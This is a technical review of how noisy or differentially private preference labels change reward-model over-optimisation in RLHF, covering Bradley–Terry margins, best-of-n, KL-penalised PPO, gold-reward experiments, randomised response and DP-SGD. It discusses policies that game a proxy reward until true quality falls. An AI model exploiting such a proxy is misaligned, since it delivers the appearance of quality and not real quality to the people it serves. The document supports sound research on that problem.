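# How noisy or privatised preference data affect reward-model over-optimisation

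## Reward models, over-optimisation and the sources of noise in preferences

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgements about which of two answers is better. It suits tasks such as summarising an article, where nobody can write a formula for quality but most people can compare two attempts. Developers use the comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, to score responses. They then adjust the language model so that its responses score higher.

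A reward model's score is only a proxy for the quality of a response. Optimising a language model for this score improves its responses at first. With too much optimisation, the language model drifts towards responses that the reward model scores too highly, so the score keeps rising while quality falls. Researchers call this over-optimisation and treat it as a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

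Reward models learn from preference labels, which contain errors because people misread, hurry and disagree with one another. Developers may also reverse some labels at random to hide what any one person chose. This noise probably does some harm, but it is harder to tell whether it makes over-optimisation start earlier, since noise can make a reward model worse without changing when this happens.

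### Preference pairs and the reward model

A preference pair is two responses to the same prompt, with a label that records which one somebody preferred. To get from labels to scores, researchers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from a 1952 paper on paired comparisons. Each response a has a reward r(a), and

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The difference r(a) − r(b) is the reward margin. At a margin of 0, the two responses are equally likely to be labelled as preferred. The response with the higher reward has a 73% chance of being preferred at a margin of 1 and a 95% chance at a margin of 3. Adding the same constant to every reward leaves the margins unchanged, so the zero point of a reward model is arbitrary.

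Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained a reward model this way on comparisons between short summaries of Reddit posts. They started from a language model that could already write summaries, added an output layer that produces a single number, and minimised the average of −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)) over the pairs. This loss has its largest gradient when the model confidently ranks a pair against its label, so a wrong label on an obvious pair changes the scores more than a wrong label on a close one.

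### Two ways to optimise against the score

Best-of-n sampling leaves the language model alone. It draws n responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward, meaning the score from the trained reward model. Raising n applies more optimisation. To put this on a common scale, researchers use the KL distance (Kullback–Leibler divergence) between the new distribution over responses and the original one: the average, over responses from the new distribution, of the log of how much more probable each has become. The usual formula for best-of-n is

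KL = log n − (n − 1)/n,

which gives 1.4 nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms) at n = 10, 3.6 at n = 100 and 5.9 at n = 1,000.

The formula is an upper bound. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) shows that it isn't exact, using a model with only two equally likely outputs. That model can move at most log 2, about 0.69 nats, however large n is, while the formula grows without limit. The formula is close to the true value when n draws rarely contain the same response twice, which is a fair assumption for answers several sentences long but a poor one for one-word answers.

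Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) changes the weights of the language model instead. It is the standard reinforcement-learning algorithm for this job, according to *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023). PPO samples responses, scores them, and shifts the policy (the language model, seen as a rule for producing responses) towards the higher-scoring ones in small steps. Developers usually subtract a KL penalty, so that the policy maximises

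average proxy reward − β × KL distance from the starting policy.

Stiennon and colleagues used the penalty to keep the policy from collapsing onto one kind of output and to keep its outputs close to those the reward model was trained on. OpenAI's InstructGPT team added it to reduce over-optimisation (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022).

The ideal solution to the penalised problem multiplies the starting probability of each response by e^(r/β) and renormalises. Only the ratio r/β matters, so halving every reward has the same effect as doubling the penalty. If noise compresses a reward model's scores, a PPO run at an unchanged β will therefore stay closer to its starting policy. Best-of-n uses only the ranking of responses, so compression that preserves the ranking will not change which response it selects.

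### The gold-reward experiment

The first evidence of over-optimisation came from human judgements. Stiennon and colleagues trained policies with different KL penalties against an early version of their reward model and asked labellers to compare the results with reference summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but heavier optimisation made them worse, and eventually the reward model's predictions ran opposite to the labellers' preferences. Testing each level of optimisation this way requires new human judgements, which makes it hard to locate precisely where quality peaks.

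Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided the cost of human labelling by using a reward model in place of people. Later measurements use a method that originated in their design. They took a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project and treated its score, the gold reward, as true quality. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. The researchers trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of these pairs and kept the rest for validation. They then optimised a language model against each proxy, by best-of-n and by PPO, and scored the resulting responses with the gold model.

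The labels in this experiment had no noise, because the gold model always marked the response with the higher gold reward as preferred, however small the difference. The team had tried drawing labels at random, with probabilities based on that difference, and saw noisier results. The curves are therefore a baseline for over-optimisation without label noise. They also leave out any mismatch between the labels and what people want, a limitation that Gao and colleagues acknowledge.

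With d for the square root of the KL distance, and gold reward counted from zero at the starting policy, they found that two formulas fit the curves:

- best-of-n: gold reward = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: gold reward = d(α − β log d)

The coefficients α and β are fitted separately for best-of-n and reinforcement learning. Roughly, α describes the early gain per unit of d, and β describes how quickly losses grow. Both change with the size of the proxy for best-of-n, but for reinforcement learning the same α worked for every proxy size and only β changed. This β is unrelated to the KL penalty coefficient, which uses the same letter.

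The turning point is the amount of optimisation at which gold reward peaks, found by setting the slope to zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so gold reward peaks at d = α/(2β), where it reaches α²/(4β). (A figure caption in the paper gives α/(2β) as the maximum score, but it is the value of d at which the maximum occurs.) For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β log d − β, so gold reward peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1), where it reaches β exp(α/β − 1).

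Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data up to n = 1,000, and it still held when they extended the experiment to n = 60,000, about 10 nats. They do not trust the reinforcement-learning formula near d = 0, where its slope is infinite. Larger proxies had smaller β, which puts the peak later and higher. More training data also helped, though the coefficients varied less regularly with the amount of data than with model size. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies barely beat chance.

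Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000. The highest gold reward that best-of-n could reach grew in line with √(log M), so each tenfold increase in data raised it by less than the one before. Their theory also implies that the KL budget should grow in proportion to log M, and that increasing it faster risks over-optimising against the proxy.

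### A turning point needs an axis

The claim that noise moves the peak in gold reward is hard to interpret without knowing what the reward is plotted against. Experimenters use KL distance, the number of samples n in best-of-n, training steps or the KL penalty, and these four don't convert neatly into one another. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needs a far larger KL distance than best-of-n to reach a similar result, and they advise against using KL distance to compare the two methods. Within a single PPO run without a KL penalty, KL distance grew roughly with the square of the number of steps.

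The penalty is the hardest axis to interpret, because its effect depends on the scale of the rewards. In the same experiments, a higher penalty acted like early stopping. It halted the policy at a smaller KL distance without changing the relation between KL distance and gold reward. The team warned that this finding might be particularly sensitive to training settings.

### Four things that noise could change

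Label noise could change where gold reward peaks, lower the peak, make gold reward fall faster after that, or widen the gap between proxy and gold reward. Evidence for one of these effects is not evidence for the others.

In the best-of-n formula, noise can lower the peak in gold reward with or without moving it. With made-up values of α = 0.8 and β = 0.2, gold reward peaks at d = 2 (4 nats, or n of about 150), where the gain is 0.8. If noise halves both coefficients, the peak stays at n = 150 and its height drops to 0.4. If noise halves only α, the peak moves to d = 1 (n of about 6) and its height drops to 0.2. An experimenter who measured only at n = 150 would see the gain fall to 0.4 in the first case and to zero in the second, but could not tell from that single point whether the peak had moved.

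In this formula, how steeply gold reward falls after the peak depends only on β. At a distance x past the peak, measured in d, gold reward has dropped by βx². Noise that halves both coefficients therefore makes the decline gentler, but it also lowers the gold reward of every policy up to the old peak.

The gap between proxy and gold reward can also change without the turning point moving. When Gao and colleagues added a KL penalty, proxy reward at a given KL distance rose but gold reward did not measurably improve, so the gap widened while the turning point stayed the same. The gap is also meaningful only if both rewards are on the same scale, so they rescaled the proxies' scores before comparing them.

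A worse proxy can change both when quality peaks and how high it gets. When Stiennon and colleagues used best-of-n sampling to optimise ROUGE, an automatic measure of word overlap with a reference summary, quality peaked sooner and much lower than it did with their learned reward models. However, ROUGE is wrong in consistent ways, which is not necessarily true of a reward model trained on randomly reversed labels.

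### Three sources of error in labels

The simplest kind of noise is the uniform flip, which reverses every label with the same probability p. A label is as likely to be wrong when an excellent answer is compared with a terrible one as when the two answers are nearly equal, and at p = 0.5 the labels carry no information. Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, call this mislabelled data and write the flip rate as ε, which is different from the privacy budget ε.

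Other noise depends on how close the two responses are in quality. In Im and Li's version, the better response wins with probability σ(margin/ω), where a larger ω means more uncertain judges. At ω = 1 this is the Bradley–Terry model, so the standard model of preferences already includes this kind of noise. The standard loss accounts for that noise but not for uniform flips.

When Aouad and colleagues drew labels from the Bradley–Terry model instead of always choosing the higher gold reward, 33.6% of 300,000 labels changed, mostly on pairs with similar gold rewards. Peak gold reward still followed √(log M) with the noisier labels, though the fit was slightly looser. A uniform flip rate of 33.6% would reverse clear pairs just as often as close ones and destroy far more information. The damage is therefore hard to judge from a flip rate without knowing whether the flips are uniform or concentrated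 on close pairs.

Systematic error pushes labels the same way whenever some feature is present. Stiennon and colleagues report that labellers on an earlier summarisation project often disagreed with the researchers and favoured summaries that copied passages from the source. Random reversals tend to cancel as pairs accumulate, but a shared preference for copying does not, so the reward model learns to treat copying as quality. Reward models can also acquire such biases by themselves. When edits improved a summary by shortening it, a reward model with 6.7 billion parameters in Stiennon and colleagues' study preferred the better version 62.6% of the time, compared with 76.4% for people. Real annotators often disagree with one another, and their labels contain all of these kinds of error at once.

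### Privacy as a source of noise

A label can expose the person who gave it, for instance when the two responses take different sides on a political question. Differential privacy is the most common formal protection. In the definition that Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, use, a randomised procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible outputs,

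Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

A smaller privacy budget, ε, means stronger privacy and usually more noise. When δ = 0, one person's record can raise the probability of any output by a factor of at most 2.7 at ε = 1 and 55 at ε = 4. The parameter δ allows for rare failures of this guarantee and should be smaller than one over the number of records.

The protection differential privacy gives depends on what may change when two datasets "differ in one record". Under full differential privacy, the prompt, responses and label may all change. Label differential privacy, the subject of *Deep Learning with Label Differential Privacy* (2021), lets only the label change, so it hides only the label. Chowdhury, Zhou and Natarajan (2023), in *Differentially Private Reward Estimation with Preference Feedback*, argue that this is often enough for reward models, because the prompts and responses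 are usually public or come from an existing collection and only the choice between responses is personal. This argument fails when users write the prompts themselves, because a prompt can reveal more about a user than their choice of response.

The guarantee also covers only one record at a time, so someone who labels a hundred pairs at ε = 1 each has, in the worst case, a total privacy loss of ε = 100.

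### Randomised response and the flip rate

Randomised response, which dates from 1965, is the oldest way to privatise a yes-or-no answer. It reports the true label with probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε) and the opposite label otherwise. A given report is then e^ε times as likely under one true label as under the other, which is the largest ratio the definition permits. In what Chowdhury and colleagues call the local model, labels are randomised before they leave the annotator, so the developer never sees the originals. In the central model, the developer holds the true labels and protects the outputs of training. Anything the developer computes from the randomised labels, including the reward model and any policy, has the same privacy guarantee, however hard the developer optimises.

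This form of privacy therefore flips each preference label with the same probability. The table gives that probability for several privacy budgets, along with the total error rate if a quarter of the labels were wrong before flipping.

| Privacy budget ε | Flips from randomised response | Total error when 25% of labels are already wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 37.8% | 43.9% |
| 1 | 26.9% | 38.4% |
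| ln 3 ≈ 1.1 | 25% | 37.5% |
| 2 | 11.9% | 31.0% |
| 4 | 1.8% | 25.9% |

The last column is calculated as p + q − 2pq, where p is the flip rate and q is the error rate already present. The formula subtracts 2pq because flipping a wrong label corrects it. Privacy at ε = 4 adds almost no error, but at ε = 0.5 the labels are close to random.

A flip rate p can also be converted to a privacy level, ε = ln((1 − p)/p). Experimenters who reverse 25% of labels at random are therefore testing randomised response at ε = ln 3, even if they aren't studying privacy. Their results are directly relevant to private labels, and such experiments outnumber those on private reward models.

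Some experimenters reverse exactly a quarter of the labels in a dataset, whereas randomised response decides whether to reverse each label independently. The difference is slight for training, since with 10,000 pairs the share reversed independently would typically be within half a percentage point of 25%. But the exact version fails as a privacy mechanism, because someone who knew all the true labels but one could count the reversals and work out the last.

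### Noise in gradients and in outputs

Developers who need to protect whole records more often put the noise into training. The standard procedure is DP-SGD, a private form of stochastic gradient descent. At each step, as Abadi and colleagues set it out, the algorithm

1. picks a random group of examples and computes the gradient of the loss for each example separately;
2. scales down any gradient whose length exceeds a limit C, so that no single example can pull the model further than that;
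3. adds up the clipped gradients and adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation proportional to C;
4. divides by the group size and moves the model's parameters against the result.

A running total tracks the privacy loss over all the steps. In one example, with 1% of the data in each group, noise of four times the clipping limit C, and 10,000 steps, the total is ε of about 1.26 at δ = 0.00001.

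DP-SGD does not change any labels, so it has no flip rate and the table above does not apply. Instead, it adds noise to the gradients during training, which causes errors in the reward model's parameters. The noise at each step has a fixed size, so its effect shrinks as the batch grows, whereas randomised response flips the same share of labels in a dataset of any size. Clipping also distorts training by reducing the influence of the examples with the largest gradients. Two reward models with the same ε can therefore have quite different errors, and an experiment on flipped labels is at best indirect evidence about DP-SGD.

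A developer could also train normally and add noise only to the finished parameters. Abadi and colleagues rejected this for neural networks because nobody has a tight general bound on how far one example can shift those parameters, and enough noise to cover the worst case would leave the model useless.

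## Theory with unlimited data: flips shrink reward margins but keep the order

We can derive the effect of uniform label flips on a reward model with unlimited data algebraically, without experiments. The derivation assumes that each label flips independently with the same probability p and that clean labels follow the Bradley–Terry model. It also assumes that every pair the labellers compare has so many labels that chance plays no part, and that training finds the lowest possible loss.

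### One pair of responses

Let P be the probability that a clean label favours response a over response b. A noisy label favours a if the clean label did and no flip occurred, or if the clean label favoured b and a flip reversed it. Adding the probabilities of these two cases gives

(1 − p)P + p(1 − P) = p + (1 − 2p)P.

*Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) bases its analysis of noisy preferences on the same expression. Subtracting one half from it gives (1 − 2p)(P − ½), which has the same sign as P − ½ whenever p is below 0.5. The response that wins most clean comparisons therefore also wins most noisy ones, but by a smaller margin. At p = 0.4, a response that would win 90% of clean comparisons wins 58% of noisy ones. At p = 0.5 every pair is tied, and above 0.5 the order reverses.

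A reward model turns these probabilities into margins. If noisy labels favour a with probability Q, the average loss at a fitted margin z is −Q log σ(z) − (1 − Q) log σ(−z). The slope of this loss is σ(z) − Q, so the lowest point is where σ(z) = Q, or z = log(Q/(1 − Q)). Writing Q in terms of the true margin m gives

fitted margin = log[((1 − p)e^m + p) / (pe^m + 1 − p)].

Near m = 0, the fitted margin is approximately (1 − 2p)m. As m grows, the terms in e^m dominate and the fitted margin approaches its upper bound, log((1 − p)/p). The table shows both effects.

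| True margin | Fitted margin, p = 0.1 | Fitted margin, p = 0.25 | Fitted margin, p = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.47 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 1.42 | 0.80 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 2.05 | 1.05 | 0.39 |
| Cap | 2.20 | 1.10 | 0.41 |

At p = 0.25, a true margin of 1 shrinks by about half and a true margin of 4 by almost three quarters. The formula above implies that the noisy log-odds are at most 1 − 2p times the clean ones, so at p = 0.25 no pair keeps more than half its margin. Chowdhury and colleagues derived a looser limit of 1 − p in their work on private reward estimation.

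For randomised response, (1 − p)/p equals e^ε, so the cap on the reward margin equals the privacy budget ε. A reward model trained on labels privatised at ε = 1 cannot learn a margin above 1 from direct comparisons of a pair, even if every labeller prefers the same response.

### Fitting all the pairs at once

A reward model gives each response one score, so its margins have to add up. Suppose a prompt has three possible summaries, which are a plain one, a good one, and one copied from the source that labellers overrate. Their clean choices follow rewards of 0, 2 and 4. After 25% of labels flip, the margin that fits the labels is 0.80 for both the plain–good and good–copied pairs, but 1.05 for the plain–copied pair. Those two smaller margins add up to 1.60, so no three scores can fit all three pairs.

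The fitted scores are a compromise that depends on which pairs the labellers compared. If they compared all three pairs equally often, the loss is lowest when adjacent scores are about 0.63 apart. The copied summary then leads the plain one by about 1.26, which is more than the cap. The cap applies to the margin that best fits the labels on a single pair, so it need not hold when the margin also depends on labels for other pairs.

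Flips preserve the order of the scores when labellers compare every pair equally often, because the fit then matches each response's average win rate, and flips don't change which response has the higher average. With uneven comparisons, flips can change the order even with unlimited data. Suppose labellers compare the copied summary only with the good one, and the good one with the plain one. The copied summary then scores 0.80 + 0.80 = 1.60. Suppose also that a fourth summary has a true reward of 5 and labellers compare it only with the plain one. It scores 1.08 and ranks below the copied summary, although clean labels would have ranked it first. Flips always preserve the majority preference in a pair that labellers compared, but the ranking of responses they never compared depends on the rest of the data. A real reward model also infers scores from features that responses share, which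 this example leaves out.

### Best-of-n sampling

If the order survives, shrinkage has no effect on best-of-n sampling, which uses only the ranking of responses. The distribution over selected responses stays the same at every n, and so do its KL distance and gold reward. *InfAlign* (2024) proves a similar result for a calibrated reward, which rescales scores so that the starting policy's responses spread evenly between 0 and 1. Any strictly increasing transformation of the original reward leaves the calibrated reward unchanged. Sun and Shen (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, argue more generally that a reward model only needs to rank responses correctly, a property they call order consistency.

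If the scores rank responses in order of true quality, drawing more samples can never lower the expected quality of the one selected, so there is no turning point. Lowering β in training with a KL penalty cannot reduce average quality either, because quality changes in proportion to its covariance with proxy reward, which cannot be negative when the two agree on the order. With unlimited data and an intact order, uniform flips therefore cannot cause over-optimisation by themselves. It requires some other error, such as the labellers' shared liking for copied text or the estimation error that comes with limited data.

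The three summaries show the effect of such an error. Suppose the starting policy writes the plain summary 90% of the time, the good one 9% and the copied one 1%, and that their true qualities are 0, 1 and −1. As n grows, best-of-n first selects more good summaries, then too many copied ones. Average quality peaks at 0.52 when n = 17. Flipping 25% of the labels leaves this peak unchanged, because the three scores stay in the same order.

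### Training with a KL penalty

PPO with a KL penalty also responds to the size of the margins. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) note in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* that order-preserving transformations of the reward keep the preference ranking but can lead to different policies. With a penalty of β, the ideal policy multiplies the starting odds between two responses by e^(margin/β). If flips multiply every margin by 1 − 2p, training with penalty β produces the policy that clean rewards would have produced with penalty β/(1 − 2p). At p = 0.25, this is the same as doubling the penalty.

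Doubling the penalty makes the policy stop earlier on the same path. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) gives a formula for the KL distance of the ideal policy over a finite set of responses, and this distance also depends only on r/β. Uniform shrinkage therefore produces the same set of policies, each at a lower β than before. The curve of gold reward against KL distance stays the same, but the curve against β shifts towards lower β, so noise seems to delay over-optimisation.

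The next table applies this to the three summaries. It assumes that PPO reaches the ideal policy at every β.

| Labels | β at the peak | KL distance at the peak | Peak quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1.65 | 0.21 nats | 0.14 |
| 25% flipped, all pairs compared equally often | 0.52 | 0.21 nats | 0.14 |
| 25% flipped, good and copied each compared only with plain | 0.24 | 1.4 nats | 0.41 |

In the second row, the fitted scores of 0, 0.63 and 1.26 are a scaled-down copy of 0, 2 and 4, so only the effective β changes. An experimenter who trained at β = 1 would find a quality of 0.06 with clean labels and 0.12 with flipped ones, because the clean run has gone past its peak and the noisy run hasn't reached it. Without measuring KL distance, the experimenter might miss this and conclude that noise had improved the reward model.

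Plotting results against training steps can mislead in the same way. Smaller rewards push the policy less at each step, so it may need more steps to reach the same KL distance. Software that rescales rewards to a standard spread would undo uniform shrinkage and remove most of this delay.

The third row shows why the cap needs separate treatment from uniform shrinkage. The good and copied summaries score 0.80 and 1.05, so the copied one scores only 1.3 times as high as the good one, down from twice as high. The policy can shift a long way towards the good summary before the copied one takes over, which raises the peak and moves it along the KL axis. These numbers are made up, with the overrated response scoring highest, and they show only that such a shift is possible. Under uniform shrinkage, flips leave the turning point at exactly the same KL distance, but this can fail once the cap distorts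 the relative sizes of the margins.

An experiment that deliberately compressed rewards suggests the cap could matter for real models. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues consider two responses that beat a reference answer 99% and 99.9% of the time. With the penalty coefficient at 1, training on the raw rewards multiplies the odds in favour of the better response by about 10, although a person would hardly notice the difference. They propose replacing the reward with log σ(reward − reference reward), which cuts the factor to 1.01. Flipping 25% of the labels on direct comparisons with the reference would cut it to 1.02.

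They tested their transformation with PPO on a small version of PaLM 2, Google's language model, using reward models with 220 million parameters. When they trained for helpfulness and harmlessness together, performance declined at large KL distances with the ordinary rewards, and the transformed rewards gave better results at every KL distance. Part of that gain may come from how the transformation combines the two rewards, but the transformation also improved the trade-off for each reward separately.

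Flips would not necessarily help as much as the transformation, which compresses only high rewards, because flips compress low rewards too. Two responses that beat the reference 1% and 0.1% of the time still differ by a factor of 10 after the transformation, but flips reduce that factor to 1.02. Flipped labels therefore also weaken the pressure to avoid the worst responses.

### When clean labels remove the restraint

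The Bradley–Terry model assumes that labellers sometimes choose the worse response. If they never do, P = 1 and the fitted margin has no upper limit. In *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) point out that an infinite margin makes the optimal policy give the losing response zero probability, however strong the KL penalty is. Small samples can have the same effect even when preferences are mixed. If 80% of people prefer one response, three labels will all agree with the majority about half the time, which makes the preference look deterministic.

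Flips limit these margins. At p = 0.25, a pair with unanimous clean labels has a fitted margin of 1.10 instead of infinity, and training multiplies the odds by at most 3^(1/β). That is a factor of 3 at β = 1 but about 59,000 at β = 0.1, so training can still change the policy a lot even when the margin is finite.

This case matters for experiments in the style of Gao, Schulman and Hilton, where the gold model always picks the response with the higher gold reward. If an experimenter flips 25% of those labels, the best-fitting margin for every pair, taken alone, is 1.10, however far apart the gold rewards are. The sizes of the fitted margins then depend entirely on the compromise between pairs, and the first table above does not apply.

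Label smoothing deliberately applies a similar limit. It averages the loss over both possible labels, giving weight 1 − α to the recorded label and α to the opposite one. When α = p, this equals the average loss over random flips. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) tried soft labels on the 10% of pairs with the largest margins in a dialogue dataset. With ordinary labels, the training loss fell quickly towards zero while the held-out loss rose, which they attribute to the model learning surface patterns. Soft labels kept the training loss above zero and clearly improved the reward model.

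Smoothing and flipping agree only on average, and the difference matters for pairs with few labels. Zhu and colleagues give an example with three responses, in which labellers make 1,000 comparisons between the best response and the second but only one between the best and the third. That single comparison has a 27% chance of going the wrong way, which makes the fitted margin infinite in the wrong direction. Flipping 25% of labels raises the chance to 38%, whereas smoothing at α = 0.25 limits the margin to 1.10 in either direction. Random flips can therefore act as a regulariser (something that keeps a model from fitting its data too closely) only where many labels bear on the same judgement.

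*Iterative Data Smoothing* softens some preference labels more than others. After each pass through the data, it replaces each label with a weighted average of the old label and the model's current prediction, so rarely compared pairs move towards a tie while frequently compared pairs keep their margins. In a test with a 6-billion-parameter gold model and a 125-million-parameter policy, PPO against the ordinary reward model began to over-optimise within a few thousand steps, while gold reward kept rising when PPO used the smoothed model. This shows that unreliable extreme margins can contribute to over-optimisation. Uniform flips are a much cruder way to reduce those margins, because they also shrink well-supported ones.

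Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues suggest that ordinary reward models are already partly protected, though unintentionally, because training stops well before the margins reach infinity. Their solution, identity preference optimisation, maximises the probability of being preferred instead of the log-odds. Probabilities stay between 0 and 1, so the KL penalty remains effective. Flipping labels with probability p turns each preference probability P into p + (1 − 2p)P, which multiplies every difference in probability by 1 − 2p. With unlimited data, noise therefore has the same effect on this objective as a larger KL penalty for all pairs, with no cap to distort the result.

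### Correcting for a known flip rate

A developer who knows p can undo the shrinkage. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan give a corrected loss for doing so:

[(1 − p) × loss for the observed label − p × loss for the opposite label] / (1 − 2p).

At p = 0.25, this is 1.5 times the first loss minus 0.5 times the second. Averaged over the flips, the terms for the wrong label cancel and leave the loss for the clean label. With unlimited data the reward model therefore learns the clean margins: 0.47 returns to 1, 1.05 returns to 4, and the margins for unanimous pairs return to infinity.

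Correcting for label noise also removes the limit that the noise had accidentally placed on optimisation. If the developer leaves β unchanged, the policy moves as far as it would have with clean labels. In the summary example at β = 1, with all pairs compared equally often, correcting the labels lowers quality from 0.12 to 0.06 because the policy again moves past the point where quality peaks. Raising β to 1.65 would raise quality to 0.14, the highest that either reward model can achieve in this example. Comparing corrected and uncorrected reward models at a single β therefore mixes the effect of reward accuracy with the effect of the amount of optimisation.

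The correction also depends on using the right flip rate. Under randomised response the rate is known exactly, but for human error a developer has to estimate it, and Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan suggest tuning it by cross-validation. Overestimating the rate is risky. Suppose the true rate is 20% and the developer assumes 25%. A response that wins 98% of clean comparisons wins 78.8% of noisy ones, but at the assumed rate even a response that won every clean comparison would win only 75%. The corrected loss for this pair therefore has no minimum, and training pushes the margin towards infinity, although the clean margin was only 3.9.

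## Theory with limited data: when reward error creates a turning point

With limited data, flips also make the reward model's scores less accurate. Whether these errors make gold reward peak and then fall depends more on which responses they affect than on their average size.

### How much information a flipped label keeps

Fisher information measures how precisely data can determine a quantity. Suppose a pair has a true margin m, so that the better response wins a clean comparison with probability P = σ(m) and a noisy one with probability Q = p + (1 − 2p)P. A noisy label then carries this fraction of the information that a clean label carries about m:

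(1 − 2p)² × P(1 − P) / [Q(1 − Q)].

At a margin of 0, P and Q both equal one half, so the fraction is (1 − 2p)². For near-equal pairs, M noisy labels are therefore equivalent to about M(1 − 2p)² clean ones. At p = 0.25, a dataset of 46,000 noisy pairs is equivalent to about 11,500 clean ones.

| True margin | Information kept, p = 0.1 | Information kept, p = 0.25 | Information kept, p = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
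| 0 | 64% | 25% | 4% |
| 1 | 58% | 21% | 3% |
| 2 | 43% | 12% | 2% |
| 4 | 11% | 2% | 0.3% |

Label flips remove the most information from pairs with large margins, because the size of a large margin is estimated from how rarely the worse response wins. At a margin of 4, the worse response wins about 2% of clean comparisons. When 25% of labels are flipped, it wins 26%, and almost all of those wins come from flipped labels.

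The order of a pair is easier to recover from noisy labels than its margin. At a margin of 4 and p = 0.25, a developer needs about 43 noisy labels to estimate the margin as precisely as one clean label would, but a majority vote of about 15 gets the order right as often as one clean label.

Im and Li reach a similar conclusion about order for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. They assume that the model's internal representations of the two kinds of example form well-separated clusters, and that training stops after a limited number of steps. Ranking error then stays near zero until the flip rate p comes within roughly √(log M/M) of one half, or equivalently, as long as M(1 − 2p)² exceeds a multiple of log M. Their result covers new pairs from the same distribution as the training data, but optimisation moves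 the policy away from it.

For randomised response, 1/(1 − 2p) equals (e^ε + 1)/(e^ε − 1), which theorists often write as c(ε). *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy* (Wu, Thareja and colleagues, 2025) gives the effective sample size as M/c(ε)². Matching the precision of clean labels on close pairs takes 8% more labels at ε = 4, 4.7 times as many at ε = 1 and 17 times as many at ε = 0.5.

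### How random flips become fixed errors

Suppose a phrase makes responses worse, and clean comparisons always go against it. If it appears in only three comparisons and 25% of labels flip, there is a 16% chance that most of its labels will favour it. With 25 comparisons, the chance is 0.3%. A reward model trained on three comparisons for each of 1,000 such phrases could favour about 160 of them.

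Although the label flips were random, the reward model's errors stay fixed once its training ends. Each time the policy uses a phrase the reward model overrates, it receives the same excess reward, so PPO makes the phrase more common.

Noise that changed with every query would do less harm than fixed errors. If a reward model added fresh noise with an average of zero each time it scored a response, PPO would average over many scores and the noise would mostly cancel. Best-of-n could still pick a lucky response, but scoring each response 100 times and averaging would cut the noise to a tenth. Repeated scoring does not reduce fixed errors. Randomising the private labels afresh on every pass through the data would weaken privacy, because each new randomisation of the same label adds another ε to the privacy loss.

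*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares selection by an imperfect score to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to have overestimated the item's value. Among 1,000 equally good responses whose scores have independent normal errors, the highest score is on average 3.2 standard deviations too high. The overestimate does no harm here because every response is equally good.

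### Independent error need not create a peak

Suppose that, under the starting policy, gold reward follows a normal distribution with standard deviation v, and that proxy reward equals gold reward plus an independent normal error with standard deviation s. The average gold reward of responses with a given proxy reward then rises in a straight line, with slope

v² / (v² + s²).

The slope is less than 1 but always positive, so a higher proxy reward still means a higher expected gold reward. With v = s = 1, best-of-100 raises gold reward by 2.5 without error but by only 1.8 with it, which is about what best-of-16 gains with perfect scores. With the same error, best-of-1,000 raises it by 2.3. Gold reward never falls as the number of samples grows, although the gap between proxy and gold reward keeps widening.

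The same holds for a policy trained with a KL penalty. Its gold reward rises in proportion to d, the square root of the KL distance, with slope √2 × v²/√(v² + s²). In the formula that Gao, Schulman and Hilton fitted to best-of-n, this kind of error lowers α and adds nothing to β, the coefficient that produces the decline.

Independent error can even move an existing peak in gold reward further from the starting policy. In the ideal penalised policy, the error multiplies each response's weight by e^(error/β). If the error is independent of both the score and the gold reward, this factor does not change the average gold reward at a given penalty, but it does move the policy further from its starting point.

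For example, suppose a reward model trained on clean labels gives scores x that follow a standard normal distribution, and the average gold reward at score x is 0.8x − 0.2x². As the penalty β falls, the gain in gold reward peaks at 0.8, at a KL distance of 2 nats. Adding an independent normal error with standard deviation 1 to every score moves the peak to 4 nats, but does not change its height or the penalty at which it occurs (β = 0.5). The policy trained on the noisy scores gains less than the clean policy at 2 nats (0.73 against 0.80) but more at 4 nats (0.80 against 0.66), because the clean policy has passed its peak by then.

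This delay is separate from the apparent delay that shrinking margins cause on the β axis. It depends on the errors being unrelated to quality and having no extreme values.

### Heavy-tailed error

A distribution is heavy-tailed if its upper tail shrinks more slowly than any exponential. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that when proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the starting policy, some policies reach an arbitrarily high average proxy reward at a KL distance arbitrarily close to zero.

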